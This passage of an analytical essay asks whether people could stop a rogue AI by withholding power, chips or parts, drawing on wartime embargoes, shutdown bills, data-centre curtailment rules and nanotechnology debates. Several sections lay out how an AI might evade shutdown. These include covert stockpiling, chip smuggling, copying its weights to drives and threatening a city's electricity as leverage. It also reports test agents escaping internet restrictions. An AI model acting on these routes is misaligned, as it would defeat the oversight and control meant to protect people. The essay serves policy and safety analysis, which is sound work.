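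The last factor is how much the cut-off harms those who impose it. At Schweinfurt, the attackers lost so many bombers that the Germans gained a four-month respite. China faced a tariff that might have closed its largest foreign market, and the United States has blockaded Iran's own ports since July. Russia gained at first because energy prices rose so much that it earned record export revenue in 2022, but it permanently lost most of its pipeline trade with Germany. A cut-off succeeds when the victim's stocks run out before new supply arrives and those imposing it can sustain it until then.

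### Would an AI cope better than a country?

An AI could replan faster than any ministry. It might redesign a machine around a missing part in an afternoon, or find every warehouse in the world that still had one. That would have helped wartime Germany with its bearing shortage, which it solved mostly by reorganising what it already had. It would have helped less with fuel, because repairing the Leuna plant took thousands of workers, and bombers could undo their work in an hour.

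Faster planning would be most useful before a cut-off began. An AI that expected one could spread its orders among many suppliers and stockpile spare parts, and few people would find this suspicious when ordinary companies are doing the same. Buyers of rare earths have had over a year of truces to stock up, and in that time an AI could have prepared for all the shortages at once.

An AI might also get far less outside help than Germany did. Germany got through the winter because Norway pumped more gas, neighbouring countries used less and American exporters sold to the highest bidder. An AI that people knew to be hostile might find no willing sellers. It would then be near the bottom row of the table, where even some ability to substitute hardly helps. But an AI that nobody had identified, or that a powerful government protected, would be in much the same position as Germany. The historical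 evidence is therefore more relevant to an AI with partners than to one that everybody was trying to stop.

Olson's argument also depends on having less important uses of the input to give up. A country at war can take fuel from drivers and nitrogen from farmers. An AI that directed a whole economy could do this more ruthlessly than an elected government, since it wouldn't risk losing votes. An AI with only one data centre would have little to sacrifice except its own computing. It could switch off nine-tenths of its copies, keep their files and wait, which no country can do with its citizens. That might be enough for an AI that only wanted to survive, but it would be a serious defeat for one trying to fight or expand, because it would do only about a tenth of the work.

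People may misjudge the harm of cutting off an AI as badly as Germany misjudged the harm of cutting off Russian gas. In the spring of 2022 the German government chose not to stop buying the gas because it feared economic collapse. Its main advisers were the heads of companies that had bet heavily on cheap Russian gas and had an interest in exaggerating the damage. Moll and colleagues find that some of the same companies announced large gas savings within weeks. A government deciding whether to cut off an AI would probably ask the companies that used it most, and they would have the same reason to say that the country couldn't manage without it.

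## Could people stop an AI by withholding electricity, chips or parts?

A government that decided to stop an AI would probably try cutting its electricity first, because that works fastest. The utility can open the circuit breakers at a data centre's substation in seconds, and the regional grid operator can tell it to do so. The data centre's owner can also turn off the servers.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (October 2026) that neither federal nor state officials in the United States had a lawful way to quickly cut power to an AI that escaped its operator's control. They think officials would most want to do this if the AI was moderately dangerous and ran on hardware that officials could identify. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, the realistic option would be a court order. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but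 someone would first have to convince a judge that the AI was dangerous and identify the building it was in.

Texas has a law about disconnecting data centres, but it was written for power shortages. When a grid is about to run short, its operators cut off some customers so that the whole system doesn't collapse. Under *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, utilities must be able to cut off large users that join the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025, with a few exceptions such as critical gas facilities. A separate rule covers new sites of more than 75 megawatts whose backup generators can meet at least half their demand. Once the grid operator, ERCOT, has used nearly all its other reserves, it can have these sites either reduce their demand or start their generators. Lawmakers wanted to save electricity for other customers, so a data centre can comply by starting its generators and keep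 its computers running.

The first test of the law came in July 2026, over a 260-megawatt AI data centre that would share a wind farm's grid connection. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the state's utility regulators ruled that the site must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, and would receive no compensation for doing so. According to Utility Dive, this would include physically opening the breakers if necessary. The developers objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The regulators replied that the developers had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection.

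Governments elsewhere could copy this approach by making a shutdown procedure a condition of connecting to the grid. But the same Texas site will have 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines, and White & Case expect that the 30-minute rule could encourage other developers to do without the grid entirely. Off-grid sites generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, although they may still have to register with the state, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

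### Why did Virginia's data centres keep running?

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, large data centres in Virginia using a total of about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid within 82 seconds. A device that protects a power line from lightning had failed, and each time automatic switches tried to restore the line, the voltage dipped again. There were six dips in those 82 seconds, none longer than about a fifteenth of a second.

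NERC's *Incident Review* found that the data centres' own controls, not a utility, had disconnected them from the grid and switched them to batteries and generators. NERC oversees the reliability of North America's grids. At many of the sites, the controls count disturbances and typically switch to backup power if they detect three within a minute. The sites then stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

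This worried grid operators because losing so many customers at once raises the frequency and voltage of the remaining supply, which can damage equipment. In a larger event on 22 July 2026, another line failure in Virginia caused about 3,800 megawatts of data centres to switch to backup. PJM, the regional grid operator, brought supply and demand back within normal limits in nine minutes. A few days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write binding standards for large computing sites. Texas regulators adopted their own rules that month, which technology companies say could cost them billions of dollars (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). These rules should keep data centres connected through brief faults, but the data centres will still have their backup generators.

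Anyone trying to stop an AI in one of these buildings would have seen the building's grid demand fall to almost nothing while the AI kept running. If the authorities also stopped fuel deliveries, diesel generators would only delay a shutdown. At a site with behind-the-meter power, cutting the grid connection might have no effect.

A planned shutdown could disrupt the grid less than these accidents did, because operators could warn the power stations and disconnect the sites a few at a time. But that would also give the AI more warning.

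### Are chips easier to withhold?

Refusing to sell chips works much more slowly than cutting the power, but fewer companies have to agree to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Training an advanced model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, which isn't possible with an algorithm once it has been published. Officials can also count chips and estimate their computing power, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

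In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They want officials to monitor shipments, and they want the chips to report their location. But far more companies have an ordinary use for AI chips than for uranium, so there are many more buyers to check.

Chip controls are also better at preventing an AI than at stopping one, because a ban on sales mainly limits growth and doesn't affect the chips an AI already has. If a buyer gets no new chips while a rival that started with the same amount of computing power doubles its own every year, the buyer will have an eighth as much as the rival after three years, even if none of the buyer's chips fail.

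Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had some of the weaker chips. It says it used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

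Other chips reached China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 AI chips in 2024. They thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips.

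TSMC has also unintentionally supplied a forbidden customer. American rules have barred it from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. A hostile AI that ordered through an ordinary-looking company might also get chips from TSMC, at least until someone discovered them by taking apart one of its servers.

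China also makes its own AI chips, but not nearly enough. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several steps, which is slower and spoils more chips.

Even so, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than fourteen. It is hard to say how much of this gap the controls caused, since American companies also had more money and started earlier. The controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from building very good AI.

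The American government has also wavered on chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the rules had allowed, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had wanted the sales, and many officials worried that a complete ban would only help Huawei. Sellers would put similar pressure on a government that withheld chips from an AI, particularly if the AI's owners were their largest customers.

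China is harder to cut off from chips than a hidden AI would be, because it has its own chip factories and a government that wants the controls to fail. But an AI might need far fewer chips than a country does. At eight chips to a server, 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers. If each server did the work of 130 people, as Binder assumes, together they would do the work of more than two million. Binder's figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, but an AI trying to survive could still find smuggling very useful on a scale that barely helps a superpower.

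### How long could an AI manage without parts and repairs?

An embargo on spare parts would take longest to work, because most equipment breaks down gradually and engineers install more of it than a site needs. If a data centre has 120 cooling pumps, needs 100 and loses 5 per cent of its working pumps each year, it could go about three and a half years without replacements before it ran short. It could last longer if it had spares in storage or could turn off some servers. A large transformer can last for decades, but a site with only one could lose all its power if that transformer failed the day after an embargo began, so the timing depends a good deal on luck.

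Such a slow embargo would be useless against an AI that planned to attack next month. It might be more useful against one trying to build an industry, since new factories need many parts before they produce anything. Chip plants would also suffer sooner than data centres, because their machines need frequent servicing, often by engineers from the company that made them.

Technicians who refused to work would have an effect sooner than suppliers who refused to sell, because stored parts are useless if nobody installs them. But most data centres can run for a while with few staff, and the technicians would need protection from anyone who wanted to force them back to work.

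### What would a prepared shutdown involve?

American politicians began proposing AI shutdown laws in 2026. A bill by the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers of some advanced systems to be able to slow them down, restrict access to them or turn them off. In a catastrophe, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown switch, but would mostly leave control of it to the companies. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) points out that controlling the switch would give a government great power over private companies, but that the companies that might hold it instead would be competing to build ever stronger models.

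None of these proposals has become law. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act in September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

Colgan and colleagues object that such proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it. A plan published by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, partly answers this objection. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would have to work out shutdown procedures with the cloud companies that run their models, covering training, AI agents and outside access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist being turned off or copy itself elsewhere. If a company failed to act, the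 state could order a shutdown, and the order would stay in force during any appeal. The tests would be valuable because an unpractised procedure may well fail in an emergency.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a much larger measure, an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI development whenever it chose to. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips were and check what people were using them for. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. They would eventually use the Off Switch to begin a global moratorium, which they call a Halt. It would last until researchers could justify resuming, possibly for decades.

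People who don't share Barnett and Scher's fear of extinction could still want an Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorists. But Barnett and Scher don't claim to have designed one. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including what features the switch needs and how governments could check that known chips weren't breaking a Halt. They describe the plan as difficult to implement and incomplete as a strategy. It would work best before anyone had built a dangerous AI, when stopping a few large training projects might be enough.

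If an AI had already spread around the world, the options would be much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three that the United States might attempt quickly and alone. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they lack global reach.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics below with electromagnetic pulses. It might take about 150 explosions to produce strong enough pulses across a tenth of the world's land, and the walls of data centres might still protect the servers. Other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack on them. The pulses would also wreck power grids, which might weaken people's ability to fight back more than the AI's.

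A second option is to shut down the internet, but data can take so many alternative routes that the shutdown probably wouldn't fully succeed, and the attempt would still disrupt essential services. The third is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer considers these programs speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and try hard to prevent the situation.

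An earlier RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), recommends that developers have quick and flexible ways to contain a system and that governments help protect the files that make up a trained model. These measures are less dramatic and much cheaper than a global shutdown, and they would be most useful in the first hours, when an AI might still be in one place.

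Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. Barnett and Scher doubt that this deterrence would stay stable if rivals could no longer see each other's projects clearly.

### Would people notice in time and agree to act?

People can't cut off an AI before they know it has escaped. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got round restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI took that week even though it ran the test itself, so an AI that was trying to stay hidden might go undetected for much longer.

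Newsom's plan would cut the time a company has to report a dangerous incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The shorter deadline would help only after the company had noticed the problem.

Even after noticing, people might spend a long time arguing. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier says he thinks it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Agreement gets harder as more companies and countries have to take part. If ten companies were each 90 per cent likely to act promptly, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so is about 35 per cent. In practice they would influence one another, so a clear order from a government they trusted could improve those odds a lot. The order would have less effect on a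 data centre in a rival country, whose government might suspect a trick to slow its AI industry.

One refusal might be enough to save the AI, because a model's file is easy to copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The California plan acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

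The most dangerous AI systems would be easier to stop than the models that fit on phones, which are much less capable. A copy of a leading model on a hard drive does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable servers. If people shut down the large data centres, the AI might survive, but with little computing power and most of its copies no longer running. People would then have to keep looking for the remaining copies and prevent anyone from restarting the AI for as long as the files existed.

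### What harm would a shutdown do?

Data centres that run AI often also handle hospital records, payments and delivery scheduling. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though the internet and electricity supply were working normally and engineers knew the cause within hours. Turning off a large cloud company's data centres could do more damage, and the outage could last longer, because the authorities couldn't safely turn them back on until they had removed the AI.

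Cutting power to a whole region would be worse still. Pumps for drinking water and sewage need electricity, and so do traffic lights, shops and home medical equipment. Data centres have better backup power than most buildings, so a blackout would harm most of the people around them before it stopped the AI. Disconnecting individual sites is far safer, if officials know which ones to disconnect.

The harm from a shutdown would grow as companies came to rely on AI for their ordinary work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the work that depended on it could stop overnight. Small companies would be especially at risk because many depend on the same few models. If a government waited until it was sure of the danger, a shutdown might therefore do much more harm than it would have done a year earlier.

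Preparation could reduce the harm done by shutting down an AI. Data-centre owners could list in advance which servers hospitals and water companies depend on, and keep them apart from the ones that run AI agents or train new models. Hospitals could practise working from paper records. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, but they would also help in an ordinary power cut. They would also make a threat to turn off the AI more believable, because carrying it out would do less harm.

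### Who else could use the same controls?

The power to cut off an AI can also be used against people. A president who could shut down any AI system by declaring an emergency could do so to punish a company that had annoyed him, or to disable an opposition party's software just before an election. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on computing could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Barnett and Scher rate their own plan's risk of losing control of AI as low, but its risk of locking in a harmful regime as medium.

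Safeguards against such abuse tend to make a shutdown slower. If a judge, a regulator and the company all had to approve a shutdown, a corrupt official would find it harder to misuse the power, but an AI would have more time to escape. One compromise would be to allow a quick shutdown that ended after a few days unless a court renewed it. But if the court wrongly let the order lapse, a dangerous AI would start running again.

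An AI or its allies could use chokepoints too. A government that depended on an AI could stop exporting chips or magnets to countries that tried to shut the AI down. If a power company let an AI run its control room, the AI might be able to disconnect a hospital as easily as the company could disconnect a data centre. A believable threat to cut off a city's electricity might be enough to make officials leave the AI's own supply alone, without the AI having to damage anything.

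## Could new technology do without long supply chains?

Withholding electricity, chips or parts can stop an AI only while it depends on others for them. If it could build everything it used from air, soil and sunlight, it wouldn't need suppliers, miners or electricians. Some of the people most worried about AI expect a superintelligent system to invent machines that could do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out this view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that a powerful enough mind with some channel to the outside world wouldn't find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure. In his usual example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to mix the proteins together. The proteins form a microscopic factory that builds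 tougher machines about the size of bacteria. These machines run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air.

Even this plan needs a very short supply chain at the start, because the DNA has to be ordered from a company. Governments could make DNA companies check their customers and orders, but the checks would have to stop the order used to build the first machines. Blocking later orders would be no use once those machines had begun to copy themselves.

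Yudkowsky calls the example a lower bound. He expects a real superintelligence to find something better, so showing that this design wouldn't work would not change his mind. His position is consistent, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that tiny machines matter so much to this argument because an AI could build them quickly and in secret, they could work without people, and they might eventually replace the data centres that people could bomb or switch off. Without them, the AI would have to build a large robot industry while hiding it from other countries, and the post names chip plants as the main difficulty.

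### What do microbes prove?

The best argument for such machines is that nature already has some. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Each one contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join small molecules into whatever protein the instructions describe. Porcupines and bacteria have nearly the same ribosomes. Proteins can also make other materials, which is how a tree produces wood. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of molecular factories in the 1980s, used the same evidence, and *The future of nanotechnology* calls it his most compelling argument.

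Fast doubling makes the starting size almost irrelevant. Suppose a microbe weighs a trillionth of a gram and doubles every two hours, as the fastest algae can in good conditions. Its descendants would weigh 100 tonnes after 66 doublings, or five and a half days, if they never ran short of anything.

Forethought describes an industrial explosion whose third stage, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories, is very small machines, because small things are quicker to build. A cube a thousandth as wide as another has a thousand times as much surface per gram. If both take in material at the same rate per square centimetre, the small one gathers its own weight in a thousandth of the time. Forethought thinks bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, so it also looks at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in number in about a day and rats in about six weeks. Forethought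 concludes that machines able to rebuild a whole economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

The animals are weaker evidence than the algae because they eat food that other organisms have already made. A fruit fly lives on yeast and rotting fruit, so its short doubling time doesn't account for the work of producing that food from air, water and sunlight. Algae do that work themselves, but they can't follow complicated instructions or build anything much larger than themselves.

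Binder accepts that some microbes double every couple of hours, but points out that they can't generate electricity, hold a large structure steady or send energy over long distances, so an economy made of algae could not run a data centre. He also thinks nanotechnology would still need to build batteries and power lines, because the strength of chemical bonds limits any battery, however small its parts. Its energy supply would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, though without that storage and transmission, energy alone might allow doubling in several days.

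Sunlight and minerals would run short too. Once algae cover a pond, the top layer shades the rest and growth slows. Algae also need minerals that air doesn't supply, and according to *grey goo is unlikely*, a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid this problem only if they needed no iron or other metals, which many enzymes need to work.

Long supply chains would be harder to avoid for computing. A human brain grows from ordinary food and runs on about 20 watts, so powerful computers don't have to come from chip plants. But nobody knows how to run an existing AI model on living cells. To stop depending on silicon, an AI would have to invent a new kind of computer and rebuild itself to run on it, and it would need its old chips until then.

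### How far did the laboratory work get?

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked for the research behind the tougher machines that Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky apparently coined the phrase, but a few scientists had worked on a similar idea. They wanted to hold atoms on the tip of a tool and press them into place, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes ingredients and lets the molecules collide at random. They hoped to build stiff, diamond-like parts this way until they had a factory that could make another factory. Their project, led mainly by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began in the early 2000s and aimed to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

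At this scale, a tool has to pick up its load by forming a chemical bond with it, then break that bond without pulling the load off again. In one paper, the theorists simulated a tool with germanium atoms at its tip placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In four out of five attempts, the carbon didn't stay where it should. A later paper used a better simulation and reported success every time, a result titotal finds hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two of the tools would stick to each other if they touched, so a factory full of them would have to keep them apart.

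Only one laboratory team joined the project, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham. They spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether they had put an atom in the right place. Part of the trouble was their microscope's needle, which has to end in a precise arrangement of atoms. On silicon, researchers can often repair a damaged needle by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. They changed to silicon, where they managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

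In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such a needle to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post said that two or three private companies were still trying. titotal guessed that, at the pace of research then, a nanofactory would take at least sixty years, if anyone could build one at all. Enthusiasts have been much too hopeful before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

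One small, underfunded project can't show that the idea is impossible, and diamond may have been a bad choice. In the comments, titotal gave self-copying diamond factories a 0 to 10 per cent chance, but was more than 95 per cent sure that something self-reproducing and more impressive than bacteria could exist. Other projects have produced machines made of a few molecules. One British team built a chemical arm that picks up a molecule, moves it and puts it down. Another group used folded DNA to attack tumours in mice.

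Softer machines of this kind would bring back some of biology's limits. One commenter explained that the point of diamond is its stiffness, which is supposed to let machines place every atom exactly. Without that stiffness, parts drift, each step only sometimes works, and the system needs other machines to repair and recycle its mistakes. The chemist Richard Smalley, quoted in *grey goo is unlikely*, made the related objection that to control a reaction, a tool needs a large and complicated group of atoms around it, "something very much like an enzyme".

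Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, to avoid arguments about diamond. But titotal pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new wording didn't help much. Readers also argued about whether the failure of one example should matter when Yudkowsky's claim doesn't depend on it. It should matter a little. Finding ten of the most promising routes blocked would make anyone less confident that an AI could find a way through, so finding one blocked should lower confidence slightly.

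### How long would the experiments take?

Human progress may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. One of titotal's commenters said the real question was whether a million superintelligences could invent a nanofactory within a few years. He guessed the chance was about 50 per cent, but admitted that he had made the number up.

In reply, titotal said that experiments would probably be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on people in laboratories would work at their pace, and people would have to build an automated laboratory before it could use one, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter thought people would only have to do the physical work under the AI's direction, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two if the AI had an obedient country to help it. But an AI with an obedient country would already have power stations, factories and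 soldiers. Nanotechnology would let it do without its human helpers later, but wouldn't explain how it got them.

Thinking faster helps more when an AI can run many experiments at once than when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If inventing a nanofactory took 500 experiments in a row and each lasted three days, the work would take about four years, even if the AI analysed every result instantly. If better theory cut the number to 50, it would take five months. Nobody knows the true number, and most of the disagreement about how quickly an AI could invent technology that doesn't need long supply chains is about how many such experiments it would take.

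Yudkowsky's best evidence that theory can replace experiments is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but they were wrong, because a fairly ordinary AI largely did so in 2020. However, AlphaFold learnt from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. No similar data exists for self-reproducing machines other than living things, because nobody has built one.

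More recent work supports both sides. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16, or about one in twenty, produced working viruses. That is a very good rate for a first attempt at writing genomes, and it could save an AI a lot of trial and error. But the researchers still had to test the designs to find out which worked. The viruses were also close relatives of a well-studied natural virus with only about 5,400 letters of DNA, and they rely on a living cell to copy them.

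Laboratories are also becoming more automated. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and Ginkgo's robots carried them out, running about 36,000 reactions in six rounds. The project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent, though people still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. Each round included thousands of reactions, so the project shows how much an AI can do when a problem allows many tests at once. Getting a molecular tool to place one atom, then a second beside it, then a third on top, may not allow that.

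An AI could also save time by modifying living things instead of building machines to replace them. Microbes engineered to make plastics, fuel or parts of a solar cell would be easier to design than diamond machines, because their ribosomes and energy supply already work. This route seems more plausible. It would shorten some supply chains a lot, but an AI that ran on chips would still need someone to make them.

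### How much of itself can a factory make?

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing factory can make for itself. In the summer of 1980, engineers in a NASA study applied this standard to their design for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A rocket would land a "seed" of machines weighing about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate it into metals and other materials. Workshops would turn these into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts into a second factory. Solar panels would supply the power. The team expected the seed to copy itself in about a year.

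They thought the factory could reach a closure of 90 to 96 per cent. The rest would come from Earth, mainly light parts that are hard to make, such as computer chips and precision bearings. Engineers often call such parts "vitamins", after the substances an animal needs in tiny amounts but can't make. Nobody has built the factory, so the figures are only design estimates, and they date from a time when robots and chips were much simpler.

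A factory with 95 per cent closure by mass still needs 5 tonnes of imports to make a 100-tonne copy. If those 5 tonnes are chips, whoever sells the chips can stop the factory from reproducing. The imports needed also grow in proportion to the number of copies. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, which takes 1,023 copies and 5,115 tonnes of imports. If the seller will supply only 50 tonnes a year, the factories can make at most ten copies a year, however quickly they could otherwise double.

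Closure by mass can therefore be a very misleading measure of independence. If engineers raised it to 99.9 per cent, each copy would need only 100 kilograms of chips, but the factory still couldn't copy itself without them. An embargo on chips would still matter, though an AI could get round it more easily by smuggling or stockpiling, since 5 tonnes of chips would now be enough for fifty copies instead of one.

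Living things face a similar trade-off between simplicity and independence. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in a laboratory. It lives in a rich broth that supplies the nutrients it can't make. Algae can live on minerals, water, light and air, but they need thousands of genes to do it. An AI designing a compact factory would have to either include more machinery or import more of what the factory needs.

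Accepting worse parts is another way to raise closure. Today's chip industry is so complicated partly because its customers want the best chips at the lowest price. An AI cut off from ASML's machines might instead pattern chips with electron beams, using equipment that is far simpler to build and can draw even finer lines, but is much slower. If an electron-beam machine took ten days to pattern a layer that an ASML machine could pattern in 24 seconds, the AI would need 36,000 electron-beam machines to match one of ASML's. No company would choose to do that, but an AI with plenty of robots and decades to spare might. It would also need very pure silicon and dozens of chemicals.

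The simpler method suits an AI that has already outlived its opponents better than one still fighting them. A warehouse with 36,000 machines would be as easy to find as a normal chip plant and would need a lot of electricity to make very few chips.

### Did science free Germany from imported nitrogen?

Inventors have removed chokepoints before. In the early twentieth century, farmers and explosives makers depended on nitrate from the deserts of Chile. Germany, one of the largest buyers, had to ship it across an ocean that the British navy could close. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bound tightly in pairs, and chemists had no cheap way to separate them.

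In July 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed BASF engineers a benchtop device that combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia. It worked at high pressure, with the rare metal osmium as a catalyst, and produced about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour, or roughly 2 kilograms a day.

BASF needed four years to turn this into a factory. There wasn't enough osmium in the world, so Alwin Mittasch's team tested some 2,500 substances before settling on a cheap catalyst made mostly of iron. Carl Bosch had to build reactors that could hold hot hydrogen at about 200 times normal air pressure. His first ones burst after about 80 hours, because hydrogen had got into the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. He solved this by lining a strong steel tube with soft iron and drilling small holes in the outer tube to let the hydrogen escape. The plant at Oppau opened in September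 1913 and was making about 20 tonnes of ammonia a day in 1914, ten thousand times as much as Haber's device.

An AI would probably have found the catalyst much sooner, because Mittasch's team could test many substances side by side, and automated laboratories are good at that kind of search. Reactor development would have been harder to speed up. An AI that understood steel well enough might have predicted that the reactor would fail. Otherwise, it would have had to wait 80 hours to see the failure, then build another reactor and wait again.

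War broke out less than a year after Oppau opened, and Britain soon cut off the Chilean nitrate. Oppau couldn't replace it immediately, because explosives require nitric acid and the plant made ammonia for fertiliser. BASF began converting ammonia into nitrate on a large scale in May 1915. Until then, Germany relied on existing stocks, including nitrate that its army had seized in Antwerp, and on older, more expensive ways of fixing nitrogen. Farmers were short of fertiliser throughout the war. A much larger plant at Leuna produced its first ammonia in April 1917, eleven months after construction began and nearly eight years after Haber's demonstration.

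Germany could do this because it already had most of the industry it needed. BASF was one of the world's largest chemical companies and could fund years of experiments with its profits from dyes. Krupp could forge the heavy steel tubes. Other firms knew how to compress gases and separate nitrogen from liquid air, and German mines supplied the coal that provided heat and hydrogen. Haber's discovery let Germany replace one import, but only because it had so much industry at home, and a country without steelworks could not have used the discovery to make ammonia.

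Eight years is short compared with the sixty that titotal gives nanotechnology, and an AI might have needed only two or three. This supports the view that AI could invent substitutes for supplies it can't get. But Haber's invention came before the blockade. If he had started work in August 1914, Germany would probably have run out of explosives long before he could help. An AI trying to escape an embargo this way would have to do most of its experiments while people were still willing to sell it equipment.

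Making nitrogen compounds at home also gave Germany's enemies a new target. French aircraft bombed BASF's works near the border in 1915. That was one reason the company built its next plant far to the east at Leuna, though bombers could reach that plant too by 1944.
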